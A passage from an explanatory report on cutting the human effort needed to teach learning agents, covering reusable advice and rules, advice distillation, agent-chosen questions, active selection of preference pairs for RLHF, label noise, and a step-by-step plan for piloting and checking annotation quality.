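A project can also get more from each piece of advice by storing it for reuse, as Bignold and colleagues did. They simulated an adviser for Mountain Car with the accuracy and response rate of the earlier students. When the agent discarded each suggestion after use, the adviser gave an average of 134,590 per experiment. When the agent kept them, 255 were enough, and it learned faster. Much of the difference arises because the simulated adviser kept making suggestions long after a person would have stopped.

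Rules reduced the count further. With full knowledge of the task, the adviser needed 254 suggestions for single states but only two rules, one for each direction of travel. In a driving game, two rules about turning away from obstacles worked about as well as 232 suggestions. The method, called ripple-down rules, lets the person add rules one at a time without planning the whole set. When the person disagrees with the agent's intended action, the program shows the current situation beside the one that prompted the earlier rule. The person names a difference between them, and the new rule applies as an exception to the earlier one.

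Bignold and colleagues did not measure how long people take to write rules. At half a second each, 254 suggestions take about two minutes, so writing two rules instead saves time only if each takes less than about a minute. A mistaken rule also misleads the agent in every state it covers. Narrow advice can hurt too, as agents advised only about the bottom of the valley ended up driving worse than agents given no advice.

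In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022) first trained an agent to understand advice by rewarding it for following simple instructions, such as a direction to move in. A coach then guided it through a new task with sparser advice, such as points to head for. Finally, they trained a second policy to imitate the successful runs, so that it could do the task without advice.

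In simulated mazes, the best kind of advice required an eighth as many inputs as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as many as a reward at every step. These totals include the inputs used to teach the agent to follow advice, which became worthwhile after four new mazes. But they treat a waypoint and a single movement as equal effort. In another game, three people per method each spent 30 minutes teaching an agent, and the coached agents had slightly less success on average than those taught by demonstration. All the coaches were researchers, and the groups were too small to show which method saves more time.

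Agents can also save people's time by choosing which questions to ask. Golivand and colleagues' Kangaroo agent did this in a simplified version of the submarine game Seaquest. It could ask only five questions, but it reused each answer in similar states. Without advice, its policy met 21 per cent of the criteria for good play. This rose to 44 per cent with advice on actions, and to 75 per cent when the expert also named the condition that mattered, such as low oxygen.

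*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger saving for language models. The system writes 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small reward models predict how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other in each pair. People then label the pair on which the predictions vary most. A pair that all 100 models predict to be an even split has zero variance and is not worth labelling, but if half the models predict 10 per cent and half predict 90 per cent, a label will show which half is wrong.

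With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating the model continually, so that the labels were for its current answers instead of old ones. By extrapolation, the researchers expect a thousandfold gain in label efficiency at a million labels. A reward model made all the choices instead of people, with noise that followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

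Real people may answer the selected questions less reliably. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that labelling the pairs a model considers closest works better than labelling random ones, but it too used artificial labels, which don't reflect how hard people find close pairs. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), selecting questions often helped with artificial labels, but with real crowd labels no method did better with selected questions than with random ones, probably because the annotators had different preferences.

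Extra noise can easily cancel the advantage of selecting pairs. If the selected pairs are three times as informative when labelled cleanly, but the noise rate on them rises from 0.2 to 0.35, the label formula gives each label a value of 3 × 0.09 = 0.27, down from 0.36.

### An order for the decisions

1. Run a pilot on the real task with the people who would do the work. Record who gave each label and how long it took, and include some pairs that two people judge and some that the same person judges twice.

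2. Measure the errors against an outside source where one exists. About 320 checked labels will place an accuracy of 70 per cent within five points either way. Even that leaves a wide range, since a label is worth 0.09 clean labels at 65 per cent and 0.25 at 75 per cent. On matters of taste, measure consistency instead, and do not count a stable minority view as an error.

3. Find out whether the errors lean. An accuracy of 70 per cent leaves about 96 errors among 320 labels. If the right answer is the longer one in half the pairs, random errors should favour the longer answer about 48 times. More than about 58 would suggest a bias towards length. Check tone and position on the screen in the same way.

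4. Deal with any shared bias before buying more labels. Change the question, give people a way to check facts, train them against an outside standard, or pay experts for the affected items.

5. If the remaining errors are mostly random, remove or give less weight to careless raters, then compare the cost of new pairs with that of training. Buy single labels on new pairs when pairs are cheap, and repeat labels when they are scarce or belong to a test set. Before training everyone, train a random half of the raters and use their measured gain in the break-even calculation.

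6. Try any method of selecting questions against random selection on a small batch of real labels. To compare single with repeated labels, copy the design of *Clean or Annotate* (2021), which spent the same 12,000 annotations either on 12,000 examples once each or on 4,000 examples three times each. Judge the results by the trained model's performance on a separate, carefully checked test set.
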